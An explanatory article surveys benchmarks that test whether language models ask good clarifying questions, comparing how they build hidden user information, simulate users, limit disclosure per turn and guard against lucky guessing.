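# Benchmarks that test whether language models ask the right clarifying questions

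## What a clarifying-question benchmark tests

A clarifying question is one an assistant asks a user about something their request left out or left unclear. Clarifying-question benchmarks measure how well language models ask such questions. Each test starts with an underspecified request, one that does not contain enough information to determine what a good answer would be. A program playing the user has the missing facts, and the model has to ask for them. Underspecified requests are common. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 queries that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information.

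*InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which the user opens by saying they need "to find a way to connect with more people" who understand what they are going through. The message could come from a lonely international student who has a full timetable and little money, struggles with the language and does not know what the campus offers. It could equally come from a social media influencer who posts about mental health and wants to reach more people interested in the subject, but has little time to research platforms, a limited advertising budget and a reputation for authenticity to protect.

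GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, replied to this message with seven tips: support groups, online forums, hashtags, workshops, volunteering, therapy and hobbies. The tips are reasonable, but the influencer presumably knows about hashtags already, and the student still doesn't know which groups meet on campus or what they cost. No single list would suit both, because advice tailored to the student, such as free evening events at the university, would be useless to the influencer. The rest of the transcript suggests the user is the influencer. The user mentions "shouting into the void" on current platforms, then a lack of time, then advice that seems meant for "a different brand". The model responded to each hint with another list, and in ten replies it never asked which platforms the user was on.

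### One conversation, step by step

This kind of test has three roles. The assistant is the language model under test. The simulated user is a program, usually another language model, that is given the hidden items, which are the individual facts withheld from the assistant. The judge is a model that checks whether a message meets a stated criterion. In InfoQuest, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is the simulated user and Selene 1 Mini, a small open model made for grading, is the judge.

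In the student's version, the assistant receives only the opening sentence. It might ask how much free time the user has during the week. The judge reads this message alongside a description of the student and goes through a checklist of yes/no questions about the assistant's progress. One of the student's five questions is whether the assistant asked about the academic schedule, and the judge may now mark it "yes". The simulated user receives the result and replies in one short sentence, perhaps that classes fill most of the week. A disclosure rule determines what the simulated user may reveal in reply to a given message; here it allows at most one piece of information. The assistant's message and the reply make one turn. The conversation stops when all five answers are "yes" or after ten turns.

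AskBench conversations end differently, with a graded final answer. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) builds the benchmark from existing exam-style questions. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, and asks what his electrocardiogram (ECG) suggests. The assistant sees a version that mentions only "a patient" with chest pain and an ECG. A single language model acts as both simulated user and judge. It first decides whether the assistant's latest message is a question or a final answer. If it is a question, the model replies as the user with the information the assistant asked for. If it is a final answer, the model grades it against the original question and the known solution, and the conversation ends. The assistant must give a final answer on the last permitted turn.

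AskBench and InfoQuest end conversations differently, and this changes what they test. In AskBench, the assistant can give a premature answer, which is a final answer given while important hidden items are still unknown. In InfoQuest, the assistant can't end the conversation, so a bad early reply uses up a turn and the simulated user continues.

### Four decisions

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) splits the assistant's job into four decisions: whether to ask, what to ask, how to use the reply, and when to stop. A benchmark can test some of these without testing the others.

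To test whether an assistant knows when to ask, a benchmark needs some requests that call for no question. VagueBench, by Zhang and colleagues, has 250 complete queries and two vaguer versions of each, and the assistant should answer the complete queries without asking anything first. Every opening message in InfoQuest is ambiguous, so it cannot test whether an assistant would also ask about a clear one. Over-asking means asking when the request is already clear or after every hidden item is known.

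People do not always agree on which requests need a question, though. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) holds that a request for information about "the source of Nile" needs one, because a board game has that name too. *ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example to argue the opposite. ChatGPT tends to explain where the river rises. Most people wanted that and get it sooner without a question, and somebody who meant the game can say so in one sentence, which takes about as much effort as answering a clarifying question. This reasoning seems right for the Nile, but it works less well for the lonely student, who would have to correct a long list of tips on five separate points.

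What to ask depends on the kind of gap. Zhang and colleagues separate unclear intent from missing detail. "Help me work on this text" could be a request for a translation or a summary, while "recommend a laptop" has a clear aim but lacks a budget and an intended use. Some gaps are not apparent from the request. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) give coding agents tasks with three to five gaps, most of which emerge during the work. One task is to count "quick pit stops" in a database, but the materials don't define "quick". The agent can ask questions through a tool named ask_human(), which acts as the simulated user.

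Asking for the right information and reasoning correctly from it are separate skills. An assistant may collect every fact it needs and still reason to a wrong answer, or collect none of them and guess correctly. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore record, for each conversation, whether the information gathered settles the answer and whether the assistant's answer is correct. If the information settles the answer but the assistant gets it wrong, its questions were good enough and the mistake came later.

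When to stop asking is the decision that a test's design most easily takes away from the assistant. A VagueBench conversation ends when the assistant answers, but it also ends automatically once every hidden item has been revealed, so the assistant can't ask an unnecessary question after that point. In AskBench the assistant can keep asking, and Zhao and colleagues count how often it does so when there is nothing left to find.

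### Why a recorded conversation is not enough

Recorded conversations are a poor way to score new models, although reusing them would take less work, because the user's reply depends on the question. In an example from Gan and colleagues, a customer orders garlic bread and a pizza without giving the type or size of the pizza. One assistant may ask about the pizza first and another about the bread. A recording contains the customer's replies to only one sequence of questions, so it has no matching reply for an assistant that follows another sensible sequence.

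*Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that a test without live users would need human answers to every question a system might ask, which nobody can collect. It instead used a fixed bank of questions that crowd workers had answered in advance. A bank keeps the task finite, but the number of possible conversations grows fast once questions follow one another. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) had 3,304 questions on 298 topics. Combining the questions on each topic in twos and threes, together with their answers, produced about 1.6 million conversations of at most three questions each. A bank also tests only how well an assistant chooses a question, because the assistant never has to come up with one.

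Testing with real people solves this problem but creates others. As Balog and Zhai explain in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2024), studies with people are expensive, and the same person will not behave the same way twice, because people learn from the first round. This makes it hard to compare a system tested today with one built next year. Experimenters can control a simulated user and rerun it for each new system, but every score then depends partly on the quality of the simulation.

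The field moved to simulated conversations in stages. Qulac, the 2019 collection by Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, contains queries such as "dinosaur", which different people send for different reasons, and systems had to select a good question from the bank. ClariQ, a public contest described in *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020), followed. Entrants scored each request from 1 to 4 for how much it needed clarification and picked a question from the bank. The organisers then added the question and its stored answer to the request and checked how much this improved a document search. In a second stage, the best systems talked to people. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) describes a language model trained on the Qulac and ClariQ answers to take the user's place. CLAMBER used some 12,000 single queries, mainly to test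 whether models could detect ambiguity. It also compared single clarifying questions with reference questions, but had no dialogue. ClarQ-LLM tested assistants in conversation, with 310 tasks in which the assistant talks to a simulated partner. It counts a correct answer as a failure if the assistant reached it without learning the hidden items it depends on. InfoQuest, in February 2025, used conversations about open-ended requests for advice instead of set tasks like the pizza order.

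### A decision problem with a hidden state

The four decisions belong together because each affects the next. The standard model for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. The state is the actual situation, which here means which user has written and what that user wants. The assistant cannot see it. An action is either a question or a final answer. An observation is the user's reply, which is evidence about the state. The reward is the test score. De Oliveira and colleagues liken InfoQuest to such a process, with progress on the checklist as the reward. The student's wishes stay the same throughout the conversation, and only the assistant's knowledge of them changes.

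Huang and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a guessing game that is small enough to work through. The assistant has to name a hidden animal and knows only that it can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Suppose the four are equally likely. An immediate guess is right one time in four. Now let the assistant first ask whether the animal has gills. One time in four the reply is yes and the animal must be the shark. Otherwise three candidates remain, and a guess among them is right one time in three. The overall chance of a correct answer is

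1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

If the reply was no, a second question about whether the animal lays eggs separates the dolphin from the penguin and the turtle and raises the chance to 3/4. A third question, about feathers, separates the penguin from the turtle and raises the chance to 1, so a fourth would not help.

How many questions an assistant should ask depends on how many points each one deducts. If a correct answer earns one point and each question deducts a twentieth of a point, the assistant should keep asking until it is sure, but if each question deducts half a point, it does better to guess at once. The order of the questions also affects how many it needs. An assistant that first asks whether the animal has feathers can identify the penguin after one question but needs more to identify the shark.

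RegretBench, by Ta and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to ordinary requests. The hidden state is one of several possible readings of the request, and the software keeps a running estimate of how likely each reading is. For example, if a question about a contestant could refer to a man or a woman, and the assistant asks which and is told "male", the estimate shifts towards the readings with a male contestant. A question that doesn't help distinguish between the readings leaves the estimate unchanged, however natural it sounds. InfoQuest has no such list of readings, because a person's circumstances can't be reduced to a few options, so it relies on the judge and the checklist instead.

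The table lists InfoQuest alongside the five benchmarks from 2026. Half of AskBench tests something slightly different from the rest. In that half, the request contains all the facts but also a confident false claim, and the assistant has to correct the claim rather than ask for missing information.

| Benchmark | Authors | Date | Domain | Hidden items, with the authors' own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
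| InfoQuest | de Oliveira and colleagues | February 2025 | Open-ended requests for advice | Circumstances that limit what would help the user ("constraints") |
| AskBench | Zhao and colleagues | February 2026 | Mathematics, medicine, science, general reasoning | Missing details, or false claims to correct ("checkpoints") |
| HiL-Bench | Trinh and colleagues | April 2026 | Software engineering, database queries | Missing, ambiguous or contradictory instructions ("blockers") |
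| RegretBench | Ta and colleagues | July 2026 | General question answering, product recommendation | Which reading of the request the user means ("intents") |
| MT-InfoSeek | Huang and colleagues | August 2026 | Mathematics, logic, biology, medicine, general knowledge | Values needed to work out the answer ("variables") |
| VagueBench | Zhang and colleagues | November 2026 | Real queries to a commercial AI assistant | The user's aims and the details of the task ("units") |

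## How the hidden goal and constraints are made

Every test needs a list of hidden items before the first conversation starts. InfoQuest uses a language model to invent the list. For VagueBench and half of AskBench, a language model removes details from a complete request, and those details become the list. Trained annotators write the list for HiL-Bench, and MT-InfoSeek derives it from the rules of a formal problem. The method affects how a score can be interpreted, because an assistant that can guess a hidden item doesn't need to ask about it.

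### Inventing a user

De Oliveira and colleagues start from PersonaHub, a large collection of one-line descriptions of imaginary people, such as a retired Finnish canoe sprinter or a football coach. They pick three personas, A, B and C, and have a language model write one sentence that A and B could both plausibly send but C could not. For the request about connecting with more people, A was the influencer, B was the student, and C was a zoning officer who enforces building rules in historic districts.

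Persona C keeps the request from becoming too vague. Without C, "Can you help me with something?" would meet the requirements, since anybody might send it. The safeguard is weak, though, because a zoning officer may also want to meet people who understand what he is going through. Some published openings are even odder. "Can you explain the significance of the year 1960?" could come from almost anyone, and "Do you remember anything about that time we were together?" is hardly a request for help.

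The model then gives A and B three writing habits each. The student uses casual spelling and many emojis, and ends messages with "thanks". A single further prompt produces everything else about the user: a description, a goal, an obstacle, five constraints, an account of how the user eventually solved the problem, and the five checklist questions. The student's goal is to build a supportive social circle, and the obstacle is not knowing what is available or how to start. Each constraint must include both a factor and its complication, such as "limited budget for social activities" rather than just "budget". The influencer gets a different goal and five different constraints.

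The finished benchmark has 500 opening requests with two users each, which makes 1,000 scenarios. Because of this pairing, an assistant that always assumes the same kind of user will be right about at most one of the two.

However, the student's needs come only from the language model. The prompt tells the model to include constraints that an assistant could learn only by asking, but de Oliveira and colleagues don't describe any test of whether it did.

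### Removing information from a complete request

A request written by a real person describes something that somebody wanted. Zhang and colleagues began with about 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant, from users who had agreed to share them. Simple rules on length and safety removed 48.7% of them. Language models then removed 39.3% that were greetings, test messages or queries that made sense only after an earlier conversation, and then 6.1% that had too little detail. Another 0.9% failed during annotation. That left 4,930 queries, about 5% of the original set.

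As a side effect, the filtering rejects the kind of requests that call for a clarifying question. It rejects "Help me write an email" because the recipient and subject are missing, and "Tesla" because it's unclear what the sender wants. Nobody knows what the senders of these requests had in mind, so nobody could write down the hidden items or score a question about them. VagueBench therefore starts from unusually complete requests and makes them vague.

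Language models first mark the words in each query that carry information and label them as intent or detail. In the request "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications", "summarize" names the task and "Help me" marks a request for action, so together they form one intent, summarising. "Five bullet points" and "focusing on the economic implications" are two details, the format and the focus of the answer. Two language models label every query independently, and a third settles their disagreements.

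The removal has two stages. The first removes only the intent, which leaves "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The second also removes details, which leaves "Help me work on this article". A language model smooths the wording of both versions. The hidden items are those on the full list that no longer appear in the request.

An average query has 1.36 intents and 4.63 details. Hiding all the intents and keeping all the details should leave 4.63 of the 5.99 items, or 77%, which matches the 77.0% Zhang and colleagues measured for the first stage. After the second stage, only 18.7% of the items are still visible.

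The first-stage example is fairly specific. Somebody who wants five bullet points on an article's economic implications almost certainly wants a summary, so an assistant that writes one without asking will usually be right. A request like "Help me work on this article" is much vaguer.

Zhao and colleagues build AskBench by removing information from exam questions instead of chat queries, so every item has a known correct answer. They take 100 questions from each of four existing test sets. A language model deletes or blurs important details in each question and lists them. For the chest-pain question, the list has four entries: the patient's age, the history of diabetes and hypertension, the sudden onset, and the pattern on the ECG.

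The automatic check that follows covers only format. If the model doesn't return a rewritten question and a list in the required structure, the software tries again or drops the item. Zhao and colleagues audited the quality of the results separately. Even so, an assistant may not need all four entries in the chest-pain example. A clear enough ECG pattern might settle the diagnosis whatever the patient's age, but an assistant that never learned the age would still have missed an item on the list.

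To make AskBench's other 400 items, the language model keeps the original question word for word and adds false claims, such as a wrong step in the algebra or a mistaken cause. For these items, the list contains the claims that the assistant has to correct explicitly. For example, a user might ask for the numbers whose square is 9 and add that 3 is obviously the only one. An assistant could ignore the claim, solve the problem from scratch and correctly reply "3 and −3", but the user may not notice that this contradicts what they believed.

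### Planting gaps in working tasks

HiL-Bench uses tasks whose solutions can already be checked reliably. Trinh and colleagues drew 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real problems in large code repositories, and 150 database tasks from BIRD, which pairs English questions with the databases needed to answer them. They chose tasks that leading models could solve about 85% of the time in three attempts when given all the information. Trained annotators then created the gaps by editing the instructions and, where necessary, the code, the database or its documentation.

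The 300 tasks contain 1,131 gaps of three types. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing, such as how full a school has to be to count as "overcrowded" in a database question. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", which could cover different lists of countries depending on who is asking. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

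For each gap, the annotators record the exact resolution and several ways of asking for it. They may not leave obvious holes, such as a "TODO" note, because the task has to read like ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues reject any gap that fails any of seven criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could plausibly arise in real engineering or data analysis |
| Criticality | A solution that ignores the gap is wrong or unusable, not merely unpolished |
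| Objectivity | The gap has one exact resolution, such as a particular separator and not "an appropriate separator" |
| Vast search space | An agent can't find the resolution by guessing or by trying options |
| Independence | Resolving one gap doesn't reveal the resolution of another |
| No contamination | The resolution appears nowhere in the files, tests, database or instructions |
| Non-contrived | The gap belongs to the existing task and doesn't introduce an unrelated requirement |

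The search-space criterion rules out values that an experienced developer would assume, such as three retries or port 8080. The software tasks come without their history of past code changes because an agent might look up the answer there. Each task went through five or six rounds of independent human review.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether an agent has to start working before it can find the gaps. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks and the tool for asking questions, but no access to the databases. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the task description.

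### Problems with a provable gap

All the methods so far rely on a person or a model to judge what is missing. In a formal problem, software can prove what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives a small example. Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? The answer is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₀ is the number she started with and x₁ is the number she ate. We know that x₁ = 1, but we can't work out y without knowing x₀.

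The task is a constraint satisfaction problem with five parts: variables, the values each variable may take, constraints that connect the variables, the values already known, and a target variable to find. The target is determined if it has the same value in every combination that fits the constraints and the known values. Otherwise, the problem is underspecified.

A set of variables is sufficient if learning their values determines the target, whatever those values are. The size of the smallest sufficient set, k, measures how much information is missing. For Janet's eggs, the smallest sufficient set is {x₀}, so k = 1.

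Li and colleagues distinguish this from ambiguity, where the words could describe more than one problem. Janet's problem has only one reading but lacks a number. RegretBench is mainly about ambiguity, while HiL-Bench includes both.

QuestBench has only problems that one question can solve, and MT-InfoSeek extends the idea to larger values of k. One of the arithmetic examples from Huang and colleagues has these constraints:

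TF = 3 × C

TW = 6 × C

F3 = TF − F1 − F2

The assistant knows that F2 = 25, W1 = 10 and W2 = 40, and has to find F3. Substituting the first constraint and the known value of F2 into the third gives

F3 = 3 × C − F1 − 25.

If the assistant asks only for C and learns that it is 30, then F3 = 65 − F1, which could still be 65, 45 or 5. If it asks only for F1 and learns that it is 20, then F3 = 3 × C − 45, which still depends on C. Asking only for TF or TW is no better than asking for C, because each reveals C but nothing about F1. So no single variable is sufficient. With both C and F1, the assistant can calculate F3 = 90 − 20 − 25 = 45, and any other pair of values would also give exactly one result. Therefore {C, F1} is a smallest sufficient set and k = 2.

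F1 and TF would work just as well, since TF is three times C. W1 and W2 have no effect on F3 and only make the problem look more complicated.

The value of k describes the worst case. In the animal guessing game k is 3, although the question about gills is enough if the animal is the shark. Huang and colleagues therefore define a separate figure for each hidden answer, which can be lower than the problem's k.

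Each arithmetic problem is a solved one with some of its values hidden. Software then confirms that the visible and hidden values together determine the target, but not if any of the hidden ones are missing.

Logic problems need more care. In QuestBench, Li and colleagues find two sets of facts that lead to opposite conclusions and both include a variable whose value makes the difference, then hide that variable. This approach can fail when two facts matter jointly. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on. Flipping both switches doesn't change whether the alarm sounds, so two cases that differ in both switches never have opposite outcomes, even though nobody can tell whether the alarm is sounding without knowing the state of both. Huang and colleagues instead hide one fact at a time and recheck the problem after each step. At the end, they go through every combination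 of hidden values, discard the impossible ones, and confirm that each hidden fact can change the answer.

The biology problems use 38 published models of how genes switch each other on and off. The medical problems use 59 diagnostic decision trees from textbooks and clinical guidelines, and the software hides the last few findings on the path to a diagnosis. In one example, a 35-year-old has arm pain. The assistant has to learn that the pain is worst in the hand, that the fingers don't change colour in the cold, and that they catch painfully when bent, which points to trigger finger. The assistant never sees the decision tree, so it needs medical knowledge as well as good questions. In the guessing game, the assistant makes up its own questions, so there is no fixed list of variables and no k defined in advance.

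### Guessing instead of asking

An assistant makes a lucky guess when it answers correctly without learning the hidden items the answer depends on. Lucky guesses can account for a large part of a score. Huang and colleagues tested this on MediQ, an earlier benchmark in which an assistant should question a patient before choosing an answer. They gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only the opening information and did not let it ask questions.

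Without the full information, the model still answered 69%, 60% and 58% of the three sets of questions correctly, compared with 91%, 88% and 86% when it had the full information. Perfect clarifying questions could therefore have added only 22 to 28 percentage points, and an assistant that never asks anything would get most of the available score.

This matters for AskBench because its medical questions come from MedQA, and two of the three sets in the MediQ test share that name. Even the blurred chest-pain question has an obvious guess, a heart attack. But Zhao and colleagues also record whether the assistant resolved every item on the list before it answered.

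In VagueBench, some hidden items are much easier to guess than others. An assistant that reads "Palo Alto Japanese food" can reasonably assume the user wants restaurant recommendations, but it can't know that this user wants a private room for a business dinner near University Avenue at about $120 per person.

InfoQuest's constraints are easier to guess than that. The student and the influencer are both short of time and money, so advice that is cheap and quick to follow will probably suit either of them. Once an assistant knows that the user is an international student, it can easily guess language barriers and cultural differences. Having two possible users for each request makes it harder to guess who is writing, but it doesn't make it harder to guess difficulties that most people share.

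Before adding any task, HiL-Bench tests whether models can solve it by guessing. Reference models first attempt the task without being able to ask questions, and they must succeed at most 5% of the time. They then attempt it with all the missing information supplied, and at least one model must succeed close to 90% of the time.

Having several gaps in each task helps too. If two instructions contradict each other, there may be only two plausible ways to resolve them, and an agent that picks one at random will be right half the time. With four such gaps it has to be right four times in a row, which happens with probability

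(1/2)⁴ = 1/16,

or about 6%.

The second check seems to have been looser in practice, at least for software. In the published results, the best model given full information solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts, but only 84.7% of the software tasks. The other three models tested this way solved 67% to 69% of the software tasks, so some of their failures in the main test would probably have happened even if no information had been missing.

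MT-InfoSeek controls for guessing differently, by turning each problem into a family of instances with the same opening but different answers. The animal guessing game, for example, has one instance for each of the four animals, so an assistant that always says "dolphin" is right in only one of them. The last column of the table shows the highest share of instances an assistant can get right if it asks nothing and gives one fixed answer to each problem, which is the number of problems divided by the number of instances.

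| Problem set in MT-InfoSeek | Problems | Instances | Highest score with one fixed answer per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 600 | 1,200 | 50% |
| Gene regulation | 800 | 2,326 | 34% |
| Medical diagnosis | 370 | 1,595 | 23% |
| Twenty questions | 1 | 405 | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic (two sets) | 3,480 | 3,480 | No limit |

The protection is weakest for logic, where the answer is true or false and a random guess is right half the time. The arithmetic problems have only one instance each, so they have no such protection. It probably matters less for them, because F3 in the example could be almost any number.

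A different weakness of QuestBench is that the assistant can guess the question, rather than the answer, because it chooses its question from a list. In Janet's problem, it can ask how many eggs she had, ask how many she ate, or ask nothing, so a random choice is right one time in three. The logic problems have about 38 variables on average, so a random choice is much less likely to be right.

### Realism and certainty about what is missing

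The more natural a request is, the harder it is to say exactly what it leaves out. The lonely student might also be shy, or might not drink and want to avoid bars. Asking about either would be sensible but would not uncover a hidden item, because neither is among the five constraints. De Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended conversation has no complete set of information to gather. In the arithmetic example, by contrast, anyone can check that W1 is irrelevant.

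That certainty requires problems unlike most of what people ask an assistant, since few users write in equations. Huang and colleagues also point out two simplifications: every question costs the same, and every problem has some set of facts that settles it. A doctor, by contrast, has to weigh a quick question against an expensive scan, and sometimes no available test will give the answer.

VagueBench falls in between. Real people wrote the complete requests, so somebody actually specified the hidden items. But the list of hidden items includes only what they put in writing, and it stays fixed for the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues note that shoppers often form or change their preferences while talking, which a fixed list cannot represent.

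HiL-Bench comes closest to combining realistic requests with certainty about what is missing, but it takes far more work to build. Each task needs trained annotators and several rounds of review, while Zhao and colleagues can turn an existing set of exam questions into a new test with a handful of prompts. HiL-Bench also requires every gap to have one exact resolution, which excludes some realistic cases. A colleague asked about an unclear specification may not have decided yet, or may give a different answer than another colleague would.

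## How much the simulated user reveals per turn

If the assistant asks the lonely student "Can you tell me more about your situation?", a talkative student might mention the full timetable, the small budget, the trouble with the language and everything else in one message. The assistant would then have all five hidden items after one turn, without having worked out that any of them mattered. Any model that can write that one question would get a top score, so the test wouldn't measure whether a model asks the right questions.

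A disclosure rule prevents this by making the reply depend on the question. The rule must define how specific a question has to be, how much to reveal when one message contains several questions, and how to reply when the assistant asks about something that isn't on the list. The benchmarks differ so much on these points that the same habit, such as asking everything at once, can succeed in one and fail in another.

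### InfoQuest's guessing game

De Oliveira and colleagues published the full prompt for their simulated user. It presents the conversation as a guessing game. The simulated user plays the student and knows the goal, the obstacle and the five constraints, which the other player has to discover by asking specific questions. The other player tries to use as few questions as possible, while the simulated user has instructions to make that player ask "as many questions as possible".

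The prompt also swaps the role names, calling the assistant under test "the user" and the simulated user "you". The checklist uses the same names, so it checks whether "the user" enquired about the student's academic schedule. The swap is probably there because chat models label every incoming message as the user's, and here those messages come from the assistant. The roles are easy to confuse, and the prompt includes a reminder that "you" are the one seeking help.

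The simulated user must reply in one short sentence and reveal at most one piece of information. If the assistant asks a single question, the simulated user reveals only what the assistant asked for. If the assistant asks several, the simulated user answers the first and ignores the rest. If the message is not a question and is vague, long or generic, the simulated user points this out and reveals nothing. It must also keep to the student's character and writing habits without repeating itself.

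While the assistant is making progress, each reply should also relate vaguely to everything still open on the checklist. This is hard to do in one short sentence that is limited to one fact. After two turns without progress, the simulated user gives a hint that should indirectly lead the assistant to ask about the next open point.

The hints partly undermine the rule that the simulated user reveals nothing in response to generic messages. In the influencer's conversation, GPT-4o-mini sent only lists of tips, yet the simulated user still revealed two of the five constraints (limited time and the need to stay authentic). Hints are defensible because a real person who keeps getting useless lists will often add some detail, and because a conversation without them might make no progress for ten turns. But they also let an assistant learn some hidden items just by waiting a few turns.

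The rules don't cover sensible questions about things outside the description, such as whether the student drinks alcohol. The simulated user has to avoid such a question or make up an answer, and a made-up answer could misdirect the rest of the conversation.

### What the other benchmarks release

In VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues give the simulated user a table of hidden items, each with a prepared reply and keywords that indicate which questions should release it. Questions match by meaning, so for the Palo Alto restaurant request, "roughly how much do you want to spend?" releases the budget without using the word. The simulated user releases every item that a message asks about, but only once, and it never volunteers anything. If the assistant asks for the same item again, the simulated user may say it already mentioned it. Broad questions reveal little. For example, "Any requirements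 for your meal?" counts as a question about the occasion only, so the budget and the private room stay hidden.

If a question matches nothing on the list, the simulated user gives a stock reply chosen at random, such as "you decide for me" or "I haven't decided yet". Zhang and colleagues wanted these replies to contain no clues, and they don't, but they are also valid answers. A user who never mentioned parking may have no view on it, so the assistant can't tell whether it has asked about something outside the list or the user really has no preference. This seems realistic, since real users don't say which of their wishes are on a list.

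HiL-Bench uses a fixed version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to compare each question with a description of every gap and sample questions about it. If the question targets a gap, ask_human() returns the stored resolution. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The replies are reproducible because no model composes them freely.

The drawback is that an overly broad question on the right topic gets the same reply as a pointless one. In the task about "quick pit stops", an agent that asks "How should I handle the pit stops?" might get "irrelevant question" and wrongly conclude that nothing about pit stops needs clarifying. A colleague would more likely ask what the agent wanted to know about them. Trinh and colleagues do accept a question that only partly overlaps with a gap, if a helpful person would naturally resolve the gap in reply. If a question covers several gaps, the tool resolves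 only the one the question targets most directly.

In AskBench, Zhao and colleagues take almost the opposite approach from the guessing game. They tell the simulated user that it is "a user, not a tester" and that it wants a correct answer. It should respond only to the assistant's immediate question, in natural words. The prompt doesn't limit how many items one reply may contain or mention compound questions, so an assistant that asks for the patient's age and medical history should get both. A catch-all question such as "What else can you tell me?" should get no hidden items, because the simulated user may reveal one only if the assistant explicitly asks for it.

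In RegretBench, the software interprets the question before the simulated user replies. Ta and colleagues define a set of supported questions for each request, each about one feature that separates the possible readings. The software maps the assistant's question to the closest supported one, or marks it as unsupported if none fits. An unsupported question leaves the estimate of what the user means unchanged. A supported one usually gets a useful answer, but some versions of the simulated user may be uncertain, contradict themselves or go off topic. Ta and colleagues say the usual causes of an unsupported result include questions about several features at once, vague questions and attempts to get the user to supply the final answer.

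### One compound question under five rules

Suppose a user writes "Recommend a laptop" and has five hidden items: a budget of $900, a Friday deadline, a plan to edit video, a need for something light and a preference for a large screen. The assistant asks, "What is your budget, and when do you need it?" The table applies each benchmark's rules to this question, although at least one of them, HiL-Bench, would never contain such a request.

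| Benchmark | What the reply releases | Fewest turns to learn all five items | Limit on the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoQuest | The budget | 5 | 10 turns |
| VagueBench | The budget and the deadline | 1 | 10 turns |
| HiL-Bench | The budget or the deadline, whichever the question targets more directly | 5 | The agent's overall step budget |
| AskBench | The budget and the deadline | 1 | 2 turns for questions, then a final answer |
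| RegretBench | Often nothing, at most one of the two | 5 | 5 questions |

The minimum of one turn in VagueBench and AskBench assumes that the assistant asks about all five items in its first message. If it asks about two at a time, it needs three turns to ask about them all. VagueBench allows this, but AskBench doesn't, because the last of its three turns must be a final answer. In AskBench, the assistant therefore learns two of the five items if it asks about one item per message, and four if it asks about two. To learn all five, it has to ask about at least three in a single message.

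Real AskBench items are slightly smaller than the laptop example. In a sample of 50 requests with missing information, Zhao and colleagues counted 3.70 hidden items on average. An assistant with two chances to ask therefore has to learn about

3.70 / 2 = 1.85

items per question. The benchmark also has a stricter version with two turns, in which the first message may only ask and the second must answer, so a single message has to cover everything. Zhao and colleagues describe this version as a stress test for situations where users have little patience, and not as a model of normal conversation. They also reward broad questions when they train their own models. A question that covers every missing item earns 1.0 points, and one that covers only some of them earns 0.8.

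In RegretBench, the assistant can ask up to five questions to identify which laptop the user has in mind, and it can stop as soon as the answers single one out. If only one candidate costs less than $900, for example, knowing the budget is enough. The assistant needs all five questions only if all five features matter, and in that case it can't waste any.

Under InfoQuest's disclosure rule, an assistant needs at least five turns to learn everything on the checklist, but it can earn full credit in fewer. The judge assesses the assistant's message, so if one message asks about both the budget and the deadline, the judge could mark both as covered even though the simulated user answers only the first question. De Oliveira and colleagues regard five turns as ideal, with one targeted question for each point on the checklist, but they found that some models finished sooner by writing long messages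 that dealt with several points at once. The limit of ten turns is generous, since an assistant can waste half of them and still finish.

### Should one question release one item?

The main argument for a tight limit is that it lets the number of turns measure how efficiently an assistant asks questions. If each reply contains at most one item, an assistant that takes eight turns to learn five items has wasted three turns, while one that takes six has wasted only one. Without a limit, an assistant could learn most of the hidden items by asking thirty questions in its first turn, and it would appear very efficient because it used only one turn.

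De Oliveira and colleagues also limit what the user reveals per turn so that the assistant has to ask its questions in sequence. Sequence matters when one answer changes what is worth asking next. For example, once the assistant learns that the student struggles with the language, it has reason to ask whether they would prefer to meet people who speak their own. Trinh and colleagues use a limit for a different reason. They want to know whether an agent noticed each gap separately, which would be hard to tell if one catch-all question resolved four gaps.

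The argument against limiting the simulated user to one answer per turn is that people often answer compound questions. Someone buying a laptop might naturally reply "About $900, by Friday" when asked about budget and deadline, and has no reason to withhold the deadline. The two questions also belong together, because a tight deadline may rule out the cheaper shops. Asking both in one message saves the user time, and a benchmark ought to give the assistant some credit for that.

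How much a tight limit hurts an assistant that asks compound questions depends on the benchmark. In InfoQuest and HiL-Bench, the simulated user reveals one item in answer to a compound question, just as it does for a simple one, so the assistant loses nothing as long as it notices the missing half and asks again. But it may take the user's silence about, say, a deadline to mean that there isn't one. With a real person, that would sometimes be a fair inference, and asking again could seem pushy. In RegretBench, a compound question hurts the assistant more directly, because the whole question may count as unsupported and get no information.

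Zhang and colleagues chose to release every matched item because they measure efficiency by the number of hidden items the assistant recovers per turn. If each reply could contain only one item, this figure could never exceed 1, however good the questions were, and it would partly measure how much the simulated user withholds. That is a convincing reason for this measure, but counting turns treats a message with five questions the same as a message with one, even though the first takes more effort to answer. It might be fairer to release everything the assistant asks for and count each part of a compound question separately.

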